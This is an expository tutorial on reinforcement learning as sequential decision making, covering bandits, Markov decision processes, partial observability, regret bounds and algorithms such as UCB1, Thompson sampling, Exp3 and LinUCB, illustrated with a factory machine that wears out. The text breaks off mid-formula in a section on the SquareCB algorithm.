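# Reinforcement learning as sequential decision making under uncertainty: bandits, Markov decision processes and partial observability

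## What problem does reinforcement learning describe?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn good behaviour by trial and error. A program, or any other rule for making decisions, acts repeatedly in an environment that responds partly at random. After each action it receives a score for the result, and its task is to maximise the total score over the long run, usually without knowing beforehand how the environment works. Doctors choosing treatments, websites choosing which article to show and robots finding their way round a building all face this kind of problem.

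A factory machine that wears out will serve as a running example. Each morning, someone must decide whether to run the machine or repair it. Running it earns money from the parts it makes but may wear it, and a worn machine makes more faulty parts. A repair costs money and halts production for the day, but restores the machine to good condition. Small changes to what the decision maker can see and what the decision affects turn this situation into three quite different mathematical problems.

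### The interaction loop

The *agent* is the part that chooses actions, and the *environment* is everything that responds to them. An agent doesn't need a mind. In the factory, it might be a maintenance program or a rule on a card ("repair every tenth day"), and the environment is the machine, the metal that goes into it and the customers who pay for the parts. Whoever builds the model decides where to draw the boundary between agent and environment.

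At each time step, the agent gets an *observation* (what it perceives, such as a wear gauge reading or yesterday's batch of parts), picks an action and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. For the machine, the natural reward is the day's profit, which is negative on a repair day. The environment then advances to the next step. The *history* is the record of all past observations, actions and rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for any situation or history the agent might face.

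Keeping the whole history is cumbersome, and often most of it is useless. A *state* is a description of the situation good enough to replace it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the exact condition, which is that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and the action, so adding earlier states would not change the probabilities. This is the Markov property. If the machine's chance of wearing out depends only on its present condition, then "good" and "worn" are states. If a freshly repaired machine is more likely to wear out than one that has run smoothly for a week, the state must also include the number of days since the last repair. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, points out that adding history can always restore the property, since in the worst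 case the state can hold the entire past. But a description that long never repeats, so the agent never gets a second try at the same state.

The agent's target is the *return*, the total reward from some point on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward's weight for each step of delay. Three rewards of 5 with $\gamma = 0.9$ make a return of 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full, which can make the total infinite if the run never ends. The number of steps in a run is its *horizon*, $H$. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.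 Kaelbling and colleagues mention that the discounted total also equals the plain total one would expect if each step had a chance of $1 - \gamma$ of being the last. With $\gamma = 0.99$, such a run would last about 100 steps on average.

Because the environment is partly random, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The agent therefore maximises the *expected value* of the return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A repair that has a nine in ten chance of saving 100, and otherwise saves nothing, has an expected value of 90, although it never saves exactly 90. Formally, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_1]$. This choice of objective matters because it makes the agent indifferent between that repair and a sure saving of 90, whereas a risk-averse factory owner might prefer the sure saving.

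### How it differs from supervised learning

Most people who have encountered machine learning are familiar with supervised learning. Someone supplies examples with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and a program fits a model that gives the right answers for new examples.

Unlike a label, which gives the right answer, a reward only scores the action the agent took. If the factory runs the machine on Tuesday and earns 40, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had repaired the machine instead. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who sees how a patient did on the treatment she prescribed, but never how the same patient would have done on the others.

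The doctor's choices also determine what data she gets. Suppose she has two drugs, tries each on one patient, and from then on prescribes whichever has the better average so far. Drug A cures 80% of patients and drug B cures 50%. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, A fails on its one patient and B succeeds. She then prescribes B, the worse drug, forever, because its first success keeps its average above zero while A's average stays at zero. More data doesn't help, because none of it is about A. A supervised learner with a fixed data set covering both drugs could not get stuck this way. The doctor can avoid the problem through *exploration*, which means choosing some actions for what she can learn from them, at the risk of a worse result today.

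When actions have lasting effects, delay makes learning even harder. A breakdown on Friday may result from a repair skipped on Monday, and the learner cannot tell from Friday's loss alone which earlier decision caused it.

Foster and Rakhlin observe that supervised learning has essentially one guiding principle, fitting a model to the data, whether the model is a straight line or a neural network. This principle is incomplete for an agent that has to act, because a well-fitted model does not determine which action to try next.

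### Chance, ignorance and hidden state

"Uncertainty" covers three different things in this subject, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Chance is the randomness that remains even for someone who knows the state and all the probabilities. For example, a machine that is working properly sometimes makes a bad part, and Cassandra notes in *A Survey of POMDP Applications* that this can happen for many reasons. Because further study cannot remove chance, the agent maximises an average over possible outcomes.

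Ignorance means not knowing the odds themselves. The manager may not know how often a day's use wears the machine, or how many more faulty parts a worn machine makes. These odds are fixed, so a few hundred days of experience give the manager decent estimates that stay valid.

A hidden state creates another kind of uncertainty. The factory might have a manual listing every one of those odds and still not know whether the machine is worn this morning. Experience helps here too, but the information it provides goes out of date. A thorough inspection on Monday shows the machine's condition that day, but by Friday the machine may have worn, so the factory is uncertain again.

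The standard models separate different kinds of uncertainty. In a Markov decision process, as Kaelbling and colleagues describe it, there may be a great deal of uncertainty about what an action will do but never any about the current state. In the hidden-state model that Monahan (1982) describes in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the decision maker knows all the probabilities and is uncertain only about the current state. Monahan treats the work on unknown probabilities as a separate literature, only indirectly related to his subject.

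That separation isn't strict, because a fixed unknown number can be treated as a hidden state that never changes, as Murphy does. But an agent has to try things to overcome ignorance, whereas it has to remember what it has observed to deal with a hidden state. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot reacts only to its current sensor readings, it does the same thing in every spot that looks the same, so it navigates poorly.

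### Planning and learning

*Planning* computes a policy from a known model of the environment, while *learning* finds one from experience. A factory that has the manufacturer's wear tables can work out the best repair rule before it switches the machine on. Without them, it has to run the machine and improve its rule from the results, losing some money on bad decisions along the way.

Planning takes computing time, while learning also requires trying actions out, for example during days of production or on patients. A problem can be easy for planning and prohibitively hard for learning, or the reverse. Murphy calls the exact solution of hidden-state problems "wildly intractable" even when the model is fully known and there is nothing left to learn about how the environment works.

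In practice, learning and planning mix. *Model-based* methods estimate the environment's probabilities from experience and then plan with the estimates. *Model-free* methods directly adjust the policy, or a table of how good each action looks, without estimating these probabilities. An agent with a known model and a hidden state is only planning, though it is easy to mistake this for learning because the agent updates its estimate of the machine's condition every day as parts come off the line. The updates track this machine's condition without adding to what the agent knows about how machines wear, and a planner can work out in advance how the agent should respond to every possible sequence of parts.

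### One machine, three framings

A factory owns several machines whose condition never changes. Each has its own fixed rate of defect-free parts, which nobody knows, and each morning the manager chooses one machine to fill the day's order. The choice changes only what the manager knows, not how the machines will perform later. This is a *bandit*, a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards. The only difficulty is that the averages are unknown, since a manager who knew them would use the best machine every day.

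Now suppose a single machine does wear, and a gauge shows exactly how worn it is. Today's choice changes tomorrow's situation, which makes the problem a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Knowing all the probabilities no longer makes the problem trivial. A repair always lowers profit on the day it is done, so a manager who considered only that day's profit would run the machine until it made mostly scrap. A sensible manager weighs the profit lost today against the higher profit that a repair makes possible later.

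Without the gauge, the manager sees only the quality of the parts, and the problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A faulty part suggests wear but doesn't prove it. One faulty part the day after a repair is probably bad luck, but a third in one week, from a machine nobody has touched for a month, is stronger evidence of wear. The best decision therefore depends on the record of parts and repairs, which the agent can summarize as a probability that the machine is worn (its *belief state*). It may also be worth paying to stop and look inside the machine, even though this makes no parts and repairs nothing. Monahan's general version has two conditions, good and bad, and three actions: do nothing, inspect, repair.

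This example comes from the research literature. Cassandra lists machine maintenance among the earliest uses of the POMDP, and *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, an early paper on computing the best policy, uses a maintenance problem as its illustration.

| | Bandit | MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do actions change the situation? | No | Yes | Yes |
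| Does the agent see the state? | It never changes, so there is nothing to track | Yes | Only through observations |
| With all the odds known, what decides the best action? | Nothing: one action is always best | The current state (and the steps left, if the run ends) | The history, or the belief state (and the steps left, if the run ends) |
| In the factory | Choose among machines that never wear | Run or repair, with a wear gauge | Run or repair, seeing only the parts |

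The simpler models are special cases of the more general ones. Murphy treats the MDP as a POMDP whose observations reveal the state, and the bandit as a case where the state never changes. The *contextual bandit* falls between the bandit and the MDP because the agent sees information about each new case before choosing but has no influence on which case comes next. The simpler models are still useful because, as Monahan puts it, "the added generality is not a free good". When a gauge shows a machine's wear, the best policy often has a simple form, such as repairing the machine once wear passes a certain level. When observations are imperfect, the best policy usually loses that simple form and takes more computation to find.

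### Where the framings came from

The bandit problem came first, from medicine and statistics. In 1933 William R. Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments while evidence about them was still coming in. He proposed giving each treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem as a repeated choice between two coins of unknown bias, with a dollar for every head. He thought it was a simplified model of how people learn, or should learn, from past experience. He scored rules by the money lost per toss through not knowing which coin is better, an early form of what researchers now call *regret*. Picking a coin at random and sticking with it can lose 50 cents a toss on average. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails loses at most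 17.2 cents a toss in the long run. If the coins land heads 70% and 40% of the time, a player who knew the better coin would average 70 cents a toss, while the random choice averages 55 and the switching rule 60. Robbins also showed that the loss per toss can shrink to zero if the player mostly tosses the coin with the better average so far, but returns to each coin on a fixed schedule, less and less often. The same schedule would help the doctor stuck on drug B. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir of the statistician, trace the name "bandit" to an imagined slot machine with several arms.

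The MDP goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who in the 1950s developed dynamic programming, a way of solving a many-step problem by building on the solutions to its later parts. Thompson had already studied decisions that alternate with new information, as had Abraham Wald, whose wartime methods let an inspector decide after each item whether to keep sampling. *The communities of sequential decision problems*, an overview of the fields that study such decisions, therefore seems a little generous in crediting Bellman with the first serious work on them. Bellman's distinctive contribution was a general treatment of actions that change the next situation.

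*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is usually cited as the landmark paper on hidden states. In his history, Monahan places others earlier, naming Shiryaev and Dynkin as the first to study the control of random processes with incomplete state information, and Drake as the author of the first explicit POMDP.

Trial-and-error learning developed separately. The word "reinforcement" comes from the psychology of Pavlov's time, around 1900, and computer scientists adopted it in the 1950s. In his retrospective *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto, one of the field's founders, recalls that the idea was among the earliest in artificial intelligence but remained marginal for decades. His work with Richard Sutton, which began in the 1980s, connected it to Bellman's mathematics. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control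 engineers as a simple, direct way to control a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are unknown. Bellman's framework gave trial-and-error learning a precise objective. The learning methods, in turn, removed the framework's need for a table of transition probabilities, which is almost never computable in real applications, according to *The communities of sequential decision problems*.

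## How should an agent choose when each choice stands alone?

In a bandit problem, today's choice has no effect on the choices available tomorrow, so the agent only has to find out which action has the highest average reward. It can do that only by trying the actions, and it gives up some reward each time it tries a poor one. Bandit theory is mostly about how small that loss can be.

### Regret

The standard version is the *stochastic bandit*. There are $A$ actions, or *arms* (after the slot machine), and $T$ rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The agent doesn't know the distributions and never sees the rewards the other arms would have given. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each new visitor and observes only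 whether the visitor clicks on it.

Suppose the factory fills each order on one of two machines. The reward is 1 if the order passes inspection and 0 if it fails. Orders from the first machine pass with probability 0.5 and orders from the second with probability 0.6, but the manager doesn't know these probabilities.

Regret compares the agent's expected total with that of someone who used the best arm in every round. If $\mu_a$ is the average reward of arm $a$, and $\mu^*$ is the largest of these averages, then

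$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

There is a more useful way to write this. In a round where the agent picks arm $a$, its expected reward is $\mu_a$, whatever happened in earlier rounds. On average it therefore loses the *gap* $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ in that round. Adding up the losses and grouping the rounds by arm gives

$$R(T) = \sum_{a} \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

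where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the agent pulls arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. So to work out an agent's regret, it is enough to count how often it pulls each of the worse arms. In the factory the gap is 0.1. A manager who tossed a coin for each of 10,000 orders would use the worse machine about 5,000 times, for a regret of 500 orders.

### Why the greedy rule fails

The most obvious rule is to try each machine once and then always use the one with the better average so far. The doctor got stuck on drug B by following this *greedy* rule. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the first machine's trial order passes and the second machine's fails, and the greedy agent then stays with the worse machine forever. Because of this possible start, the agent loses an average of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 orders per round, which comes to 200 orders over 10,000 rounds and 20,000 over a million. Longer trials make such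 a start less likely, but it remains possible with any fixed number of trials, so regret still grows in proportion to $T$.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when this happens in general. In the paper's basic setting, the agent has a finite list of possible reward patterns, one of which is true, and always acts on the pattern that best fits its data. The greedy rule fails if the list contains a *decoy*, a false pattern in which a worse arm appears best and has its true average reward. In the factory example, one decoy is the pattern in which the first machine's pass rate is 0.5 and the second's is 0.4. An agent that accepts this decoy uses only the first machine, whose orders really do pass half the time, so no later result counts against the decoy.

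If the manager knew that the two rates added up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because a rate of 0.5 for one machine would imply 0.6 for the other. The greedy rule would then succeed, but so would almost any sensible rule. In this analysis, a rule fails if the agent has some chance of getting stuck for ever, even a very small one. Slivkins and colleagues also give practical reasons for liking the greedy rule. Exploration gives today's user worse service to benefit later users, it takes extra engineering, and a shop can't force customers to try unfamiliar products.

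### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest fix is to explore at random now and then. An *epsilon-greedy* agent picks a random arm with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the arm with the best average so far. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factory explores on about 1,000 of its 10,000 orders, and half of these go to the worse machine. The factory loses about 50 orders this way, which isn't much. But the agent keeps exploring at the same rate even after it's clear which machine is better, so the loss grows to about 5,000 after a million orders.

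Shrinking $\epsilon$ over time therefore makes sense. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that if $\epsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, regret grows only like $\ln T$. But setting this schedule requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best, which the agent usually doesn't have.

In their experiments, they ran several rules for 100,000 rounds on each of seven sets of two or ten arms with 0/1 rewards, and a well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule almost always did best. However, they gave it the true gap and searched for a good value of its other setting separately for each set of arms. No single value worked reasonably well on all of them, and performance quickly got worse with a poor value. Nobody can do that tuning in advance in a real bandit problem, so I would not conclude from these results that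 epsilon-greedy is the best choice there.

An agent that doesn't know the gap can shrink $\epsilon$ more slowly, roughly in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$. Regret then grows at most like $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, for any set of arms. Slivkins points out that the schedule still ignores the results of earlier pulls, so the agent explores a clearly poor arm as often as one that may well be the best.

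### Upper confidence bounds

A better rule explores an arm only while that arm could still plausibly be the best. For each arm the agent computes an optimistic estimate of the average reward, an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), and it picks the arm with the highest one. In UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed, the agent pulls every arm once and then, in round $t$, picks the arm with the largest index

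$$\bar\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. The square root is a margin of error. It shrinks as the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent neglects it. For a given number of pulls, the chance that an arm's true average lies above its index is at most $t^{-4}$, or one in a hundred million at round 100.

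Suppose that at round 100 one arm has averaged 0.62 over 80 pulls and another has averaged 0.50 over 20. Their indices are

- 0.62 + 0.34 = 0.96 for the first arm
- 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18 for the second arm

The agent picks the second arm, despite its lower average, because 20 pulls give only a rough estimate of its true mean. If that arm kept averaging 0.50, its margin would shrink with every pull, and the agent would return to the first arm after about 25 more rounds.

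The proof that this works is short. Suppose that no true average lies outside its margin of error, and that the agent nevertheless picks a worse arm. That arm's index must be at least as high as the best arm's index, which is at least $\mu^*$. The worse arm's index is also at most its true average plus two margins, one for the possible error in $\bar\mu_a$ and one that the rule adds. So the gap is at most two margins:

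$$\Delta_a \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad n_a \le \frac{8\ln t}{\Delta_a^2}.$$

Once the agent has pulled a worse arm more times than this, it stops picking that arm until $\ln t$ has grown enough to allow another try. Multiplying this count by the gap bounds the regret from each worse arm by $8\ln T/\Delta_a$, plus a small constant for the rare rounds in which a margin fails.

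For the two machines, this guarantee limits regret to 737 orders at $T$ = 10,000, which is worse than the 500 that a coin toss would lose. It becomes better than a coin toss only after about 15,000 orders. The actual regret can be much lower than the guarantee, though. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) describes later work that used narrower margins to reduce the factor of 8 to just above 1/2. The leading term for the two machines would then be about 46 orders.

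### Thompson sampling

An agent can follow Thompson's 1933 rule without calculating the probability that each arm is best. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the procedure for rewards of 0 or 1. The agent counts each arm's successes $S_a$ and failures $F_a$. In each round, it draws a random number for each arm from the distribution Beta($S_a + 1$, $F_a + 1$), which describes how plausible each possible success rate is given those results. It pulls the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's counts. At first the distribution treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and it narrows around the true rate as results come in. If rewards can lie between 0 and 1, the agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the reward, and counts heads as a success.

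If one arm has 50 successes in 80 pulls and another has 10 in 20, much like the pair in the UCB example, a Thompson agent draws a higher value for the second arm, and so picks it, about 15% of the time. UCB1 is certain to pick the second arm next. A Thompson agent can also recover from the unlucky start that traps the greedy agent. After one success on the worse machine and one failure on the better one, it still has a one in six chance of choosing the better machine next.

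Thompson sampling uses Bayesian probabilities, but it isn't the Bayes-optimal plan, which for discounted rewards comes from a calculation known as the Gittins index.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins (1985) proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that no rule can do much better than logarithmic regret if it works on every set of arms. A rule works in this sense if, for any fixed arms, its regret eventually grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$, even $T^{0.01}$. Some such condition is necessary because always using the second machine has no regret in this factory, although it would do terribly in a factory where the first machine was better.

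For 0/1 rewards, the bound is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\ln T} \;\ge \sum_{a:\,\mu_a<\mu^*} \frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} + p\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much evidence one result gives, on average, that an arm's success rate is $p$ and not $q$. For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$ it is only 0.0204, because a single order gives very little evidence for distinguishing such similar rates.

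The proof compares the true factory with an imaginary one in which the first machine's rate is 0.601 and the second machine's is still 0.6. A rule that meets the condition must use the first machine nearly all the time in the imaginary factory, where that machine is best, but rarely in the true one. Only results from the first machine can distinguish the two factories, so the rule must use it often enough to rule out the imaginary factory.

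In the true factory, when $T$ is large, the rule will almost certainly use the first machine, the worse one, at least $0.9\ln T/0.0204$ times. Each order on that machine adds about 0.02 to the logarithm of how much more probable the record is in the true factory than in the imaginary one. If the rule used the machine fewer times than this bound, the record would typically be at most $T^{0.95}$ times as probable in the true factory as in the imaginary one. But in the imaginary factory, so few uses would mean nearly $T$ wrong choices, and the condition on the rule keeps the probability of that below about $T^{-0.99}$. The probability of so few uses in the true factory is therefore at most about $T^{0.95} \times T^{-0.99} = T^{-0.04}$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

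For the two machines, the bound on regret is about $4.9\ln T$. At $T$ = 10,000 this is about 45 orders, from some 450 uses of the worse machine, compared with 500 orders for random choice. The bound is asymptotic. It describes how fast regret must grow in the very long run, so 45 is not a minimum for 10,000 rounds.

In practice, regret can differ greatly from the Lai–Robbins curve. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) ran Thompson sampling on six arms with success rates between 0.005 and 0.05, and its average regret stayed below the curve unless $T$ was extremely large. They proved that regret is nearly proportional to $T$ at first, while the agent has too little data to tell the arms apart. Regret grows logarithmically only in the final phase, when new results mostly confirm what the agent has already learned, and many applications may never run long enough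 to reach it.

Several rules, including KL-UCB, reach the bound exactly in the long run. KL-UCB replaces UCB1's margin with one based on the divergence. This makes little difference for rates near 0.5. But for click rates of 1% and 2%, the bound requires about $320\ln T$ pulls of the worse arm, while a margin that doesn't account for how little clicks vary at such low rates leads to at least $5{,}000\ln T$ in the standard analysis.

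In *Thompson Sampling*, published 79 years after Thompson's paper, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved that Thompson sampling also reaches the bound for 0/1 rewards. The UCB argument relies on the best arm's index almost never falling below that arm's true average. A Thompson draw for the best arm falls below that average about half the time, so they had to show in another way that the agent doesn't neglect the best arm for long. In their experiments, Thompson sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB and the other rules then known to reach the bound.

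### Worst-case rates

The Lai–Robbins figure becomes useless when the arms are very similar. If the two machines' rates were 0.50 and 0.51, it would be about $50\ln T$, or 460 orders at $T$ = 10,000, but an agent that used the worse machine every time would lose only 100. For a limited number of rounds, a more sensible measure is how much a rule can lose on the worst possible set of arms.

Gaps of intermediate size between the arms' averages are the hardest for an agent. It notices a large gap quickly, and a tiny one adds little regret even if the agent never notices it. Distinguishing arms whose averages differ by $\Delta$ takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of each, so the trouble is greatest when $\Delta$ is around $\sqrt{A/T}$, or about 0.014 with two arms and 10,000 rounds. The agent then runs out of rounds just as the difference becomes visible. Regret in this case grows roughly as $\sqrt{AT}$,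 and no rule can avoid this. Garivier and colleagues give the lower bound as $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{AT}$ when there are at least as many rounds as arms. This is only 7 orders in the example, so its growth rate is more informative than its size.

UCB1 comes close to this rate. Arms with a gap below some threshold $\varepsilon$ together add at most $\varepsilon T$ to the regret, and each of the others adds at most about $\ln T/\varepsilon$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to balance the two contributions gives a regret of order $\sqrt{AT\ln T}$. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves the same rate for Thompson sampling. MOSS, a variant of UCB that reduces an arm's margin faster as its pulls add up, removes the logarithm and reaches order $\sqrt{AT}$. Ren and Zhang list newer rules that achieve both this rate and the Lai–Robbins bound.

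The standard regret bound for epsilon-greedy grows as $T^{2/3}$, and a simpler rule shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the agent tries each of two arms $N$ times and then commits to the one with the better average. The trials add at most $N$ to the regret. The averages may be off by about $\sqrt{\ln T/N}$, so the agent may commit to an arm that is worse by that much, which adds up to $T\sqrt{\ln T/N}$ over the remaining rounds. More trials raise the first term and lower the second. The two balance when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$, and regret is then of the same order. Epsilon-greedy spreads the same amount of exploration over time. When $T$ rises from 10,000 to a million, $T^{2/3}$ grows about 22-fold, $\sqrt{T}$ grows tenfold, and $\ln T$ grows by half.

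Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, explain why regret can be logarithmic even though no rule can beat $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. The two results fix the arms and $T$ in different orders. Lai and Robbins fix the arms and then let $T$ grow, so any gap between the arms eventually becomes easy to detect. For the worst-case bound, the arms are chosen after $T$ is fixed, so the gap can always be too small to detect reliably in the time available.

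### When an adversary sets the rewards

Sometimes the rewards don't come from fixed distributions. In an example from Auer and colleagues, a sender repeatedly picks a route through a communication network, and the delay on each route changes with traffic that nobody can model well. They make no statistical assumptions about the rewards, which can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, as if an opponent had chosen them to make the agent do badly.

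Regret now needs a different benchmark, because no arm has a true average. It is usually measured against the single arm with the highest total reward over the actual sequence. This can be a weak standard. If one route is perfect for the first half and useless afterwards, and another is the reverse, always taking one route earns only half the reward of switching at the midpoint. Auer and colleagues also give guarantees relative to sequences that switch between arms, but these get worse as the number of switches rises.

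An agent has to randomise here because it can do very badly if its choices are predictable. With two arms, an opponent who knows the agent's rule can always assign a reward of 0 to the arm it is about to pick and 1 to the other. Over $T$ rounds, the agent earns nothing, while always picking one of the arms would have earned at least $T/2$. UCB1 is vulnerable to this because past results fully determine its choices.

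The Exp3 algorithm keeps a weight for each arm. It usually picks arms with probabilities proportional to their weights, but in a small fraction of rounds it picks uniformly at random, so it keeps trying every arm. After each pull, it estimates the arm's reward by dividing the observed reward by the probability of picking that arm, which corrects for seeing some arms less often than others. For example, if an arm had a 20% chance of being picked and gave a reward of 0.5, its estimate for the round is 2.5. Arms that weren't picked get an estimate of 0, so the estimate is right on average, since 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Exp3 then multiplies the picked arm's weight by an exponential function of its estimate.

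With $T$ known in advance, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most $2.63\sqrt{TA\ln A}$ for every possible sequence of rewards. For two arms and 10,000 rounds this bound is about 310, whereas choosing by coin toss has an expected regret of 5,000 if one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Dropping all assumptions about the rewards therefore raises worst-case regret only a little, and the rate is still close to $\sqrt{AT}$. However, the agent loses the guarantee of logarithmic regret when the rewards are in fact drawn from fixed distributions.

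Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, avoid even that loss with a randomised rule whose regret is within a constant factor of the best possible in both settings. The rule doesn't require advance information about which setting applies or how long the run will last. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) defines the goal as regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against an adversary and $\ln T$ when each arm's distribution is fixed. The logarithmic guarantee also holds in some intermediate cases, including one where an adversary corrupts part of an otherwise random sequence of rewards.

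## What if the best choice depends on the case at hand?

Suppose half of the factory's orders are for steel parts and half for aluminium, and the reward for an order is the share of its parts that pass inspection. The old machine averages 0.9 on steel and 0.3 on aluminium, while the new machine averages 0.5 and 0.7. Either machine averages 0.6 if it handles every order. A manager who sends steel to the old machine and aluminium to the new one averages 0.8. An ordinary bandit algorithm cannot find this rule because it compares only the machines' overall averages.

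In a *contextual bandit*, the agent observes a *context* $x_t$ (here, the metal) at the start of each round. It then picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward whose average, $f^*(x_t, a_t)$, depends on both. Regret compares the agent with someone who knows the best action for every context:

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\max_a f^*(x_t,a) - f^*(x_t,a_t)\Big)\right].$$

This standard is stricter than the previous one. Always using the old machine would have no regret in the ordinary bandit, since neither machine is better overall, but here it loses 0.2 per order.

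If the contexts come from a fixed distribution, a contextual bandit is an MDP with a horizon of one, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out. Each round is a complete episode in which the context is the start state and the agent acts once. The next episode starts from a new context that doesn't depend on the action.

### One outcome per case

If the factory could run every order on both machines, it would have an ordinary supervised learning problem. Slivkins shows that when the rewards of all actions are visible, finding the policy that would have done best on past cases is a standard classification task.

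A bandit agent sees only the outcome of the action it took, just as the doctor choosing between two drugs sees only the effect of the one prescribed. Researchers often turn labelled data sets, such as images of handwritten digits, into bandit problems for testing by hiding the labels and giving a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that guesses 3 and gets 0 learns only that the digit isn't a 3.

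With only two metals, the factory could run a separate copy of UCB1 for each. But Slivkins's regret bound for this approach grows with the square root of the number of contexts. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a customer make about a million contexts, most of which would never come up twice. The agent therefore needs a model that applies what it learns from one context to similar ones.

### LinUCB

The simplest such model is linear. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, describe the context by a list of numbers $x$ and assume that the average reward of action $a$ is a weighted sum of them, $x^\top\theta_a$, with unknown weights $\theta_a$. Their algorithm, LinUCB, estimates the weights by *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. It then picks the action with the largest index

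$$x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top M_a^{-1}x}, \qquad M_a = I + \sum_{s:\,a_s=a} x_s x_s^\top.$$

The square root is a margin of error, as in UCB1, and $\alpha$ scales it. The matrix $M_a$ records the kinds of cases in which the agent has tried action $a$, so the margin is smaller when the agent has tried $a$ in similar cases.

For the factory, let $x$ contain an order's share of steel and its share of aluminium. Suppose the old machine has done 99 steel orders and 3 aluminium orders. Its margin, before it is multiplied by $\alpha$, is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ for steel and $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ for aluminium. For an order that is half steel and half aluminium, the margin is about 0.25, even though the machine has never done such an order.

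If all the actions share one list of $d$ weights, a version of LinUCB has regret of at most about $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of contexts.

### Why optimism can fail

LinUCB's success depends on the linear model. Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which an optimistic agent does badly with a different set of models. The example has $N$ contexts and two actions. The true reward is always 0.5 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. The agent's list of possible models contains the true model and $N$ false ones. Each false model matches the true one in every context except one, where it predicts a reward of 0 for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

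When a context appears for the first time, the agent has no evidence against the false model for that context. The bad action might pay 1 there, so the optimistic agent tries it and loses 0.5. This rules out only that one false model, so the agent makes the same mistake in each new context. Over 1,000 contexts it loses 500, whereas a supervised learner's error would typically grow only with the logarithm of the number of models, which is about 7.

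The exploration is also unnecessary, because the agent could have refuted the same false model by trying the good action, without giving up any reward. The false model predicts a reward of 0 for that action, and the agent would have received 0.5. An optimistic agent considers how good an action might be but not what it could learn from the alternatives. This does less harm in a linear model, where the agent can be uncertain in only $d$ independent directions.

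### SquareCB

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, solve this problem with an algorithm called SquareCB, which can use any regression method, such as a decision tree or a neural network. In each round, the regression model predicts a reward $\hat y_a$ for every action. Let $b$ be the action with the highest prediction. SquareCB picks each other action with probability

$$p_a = \frac{1}{A + \gamma(\hat y_b - \hat y_a)}$$

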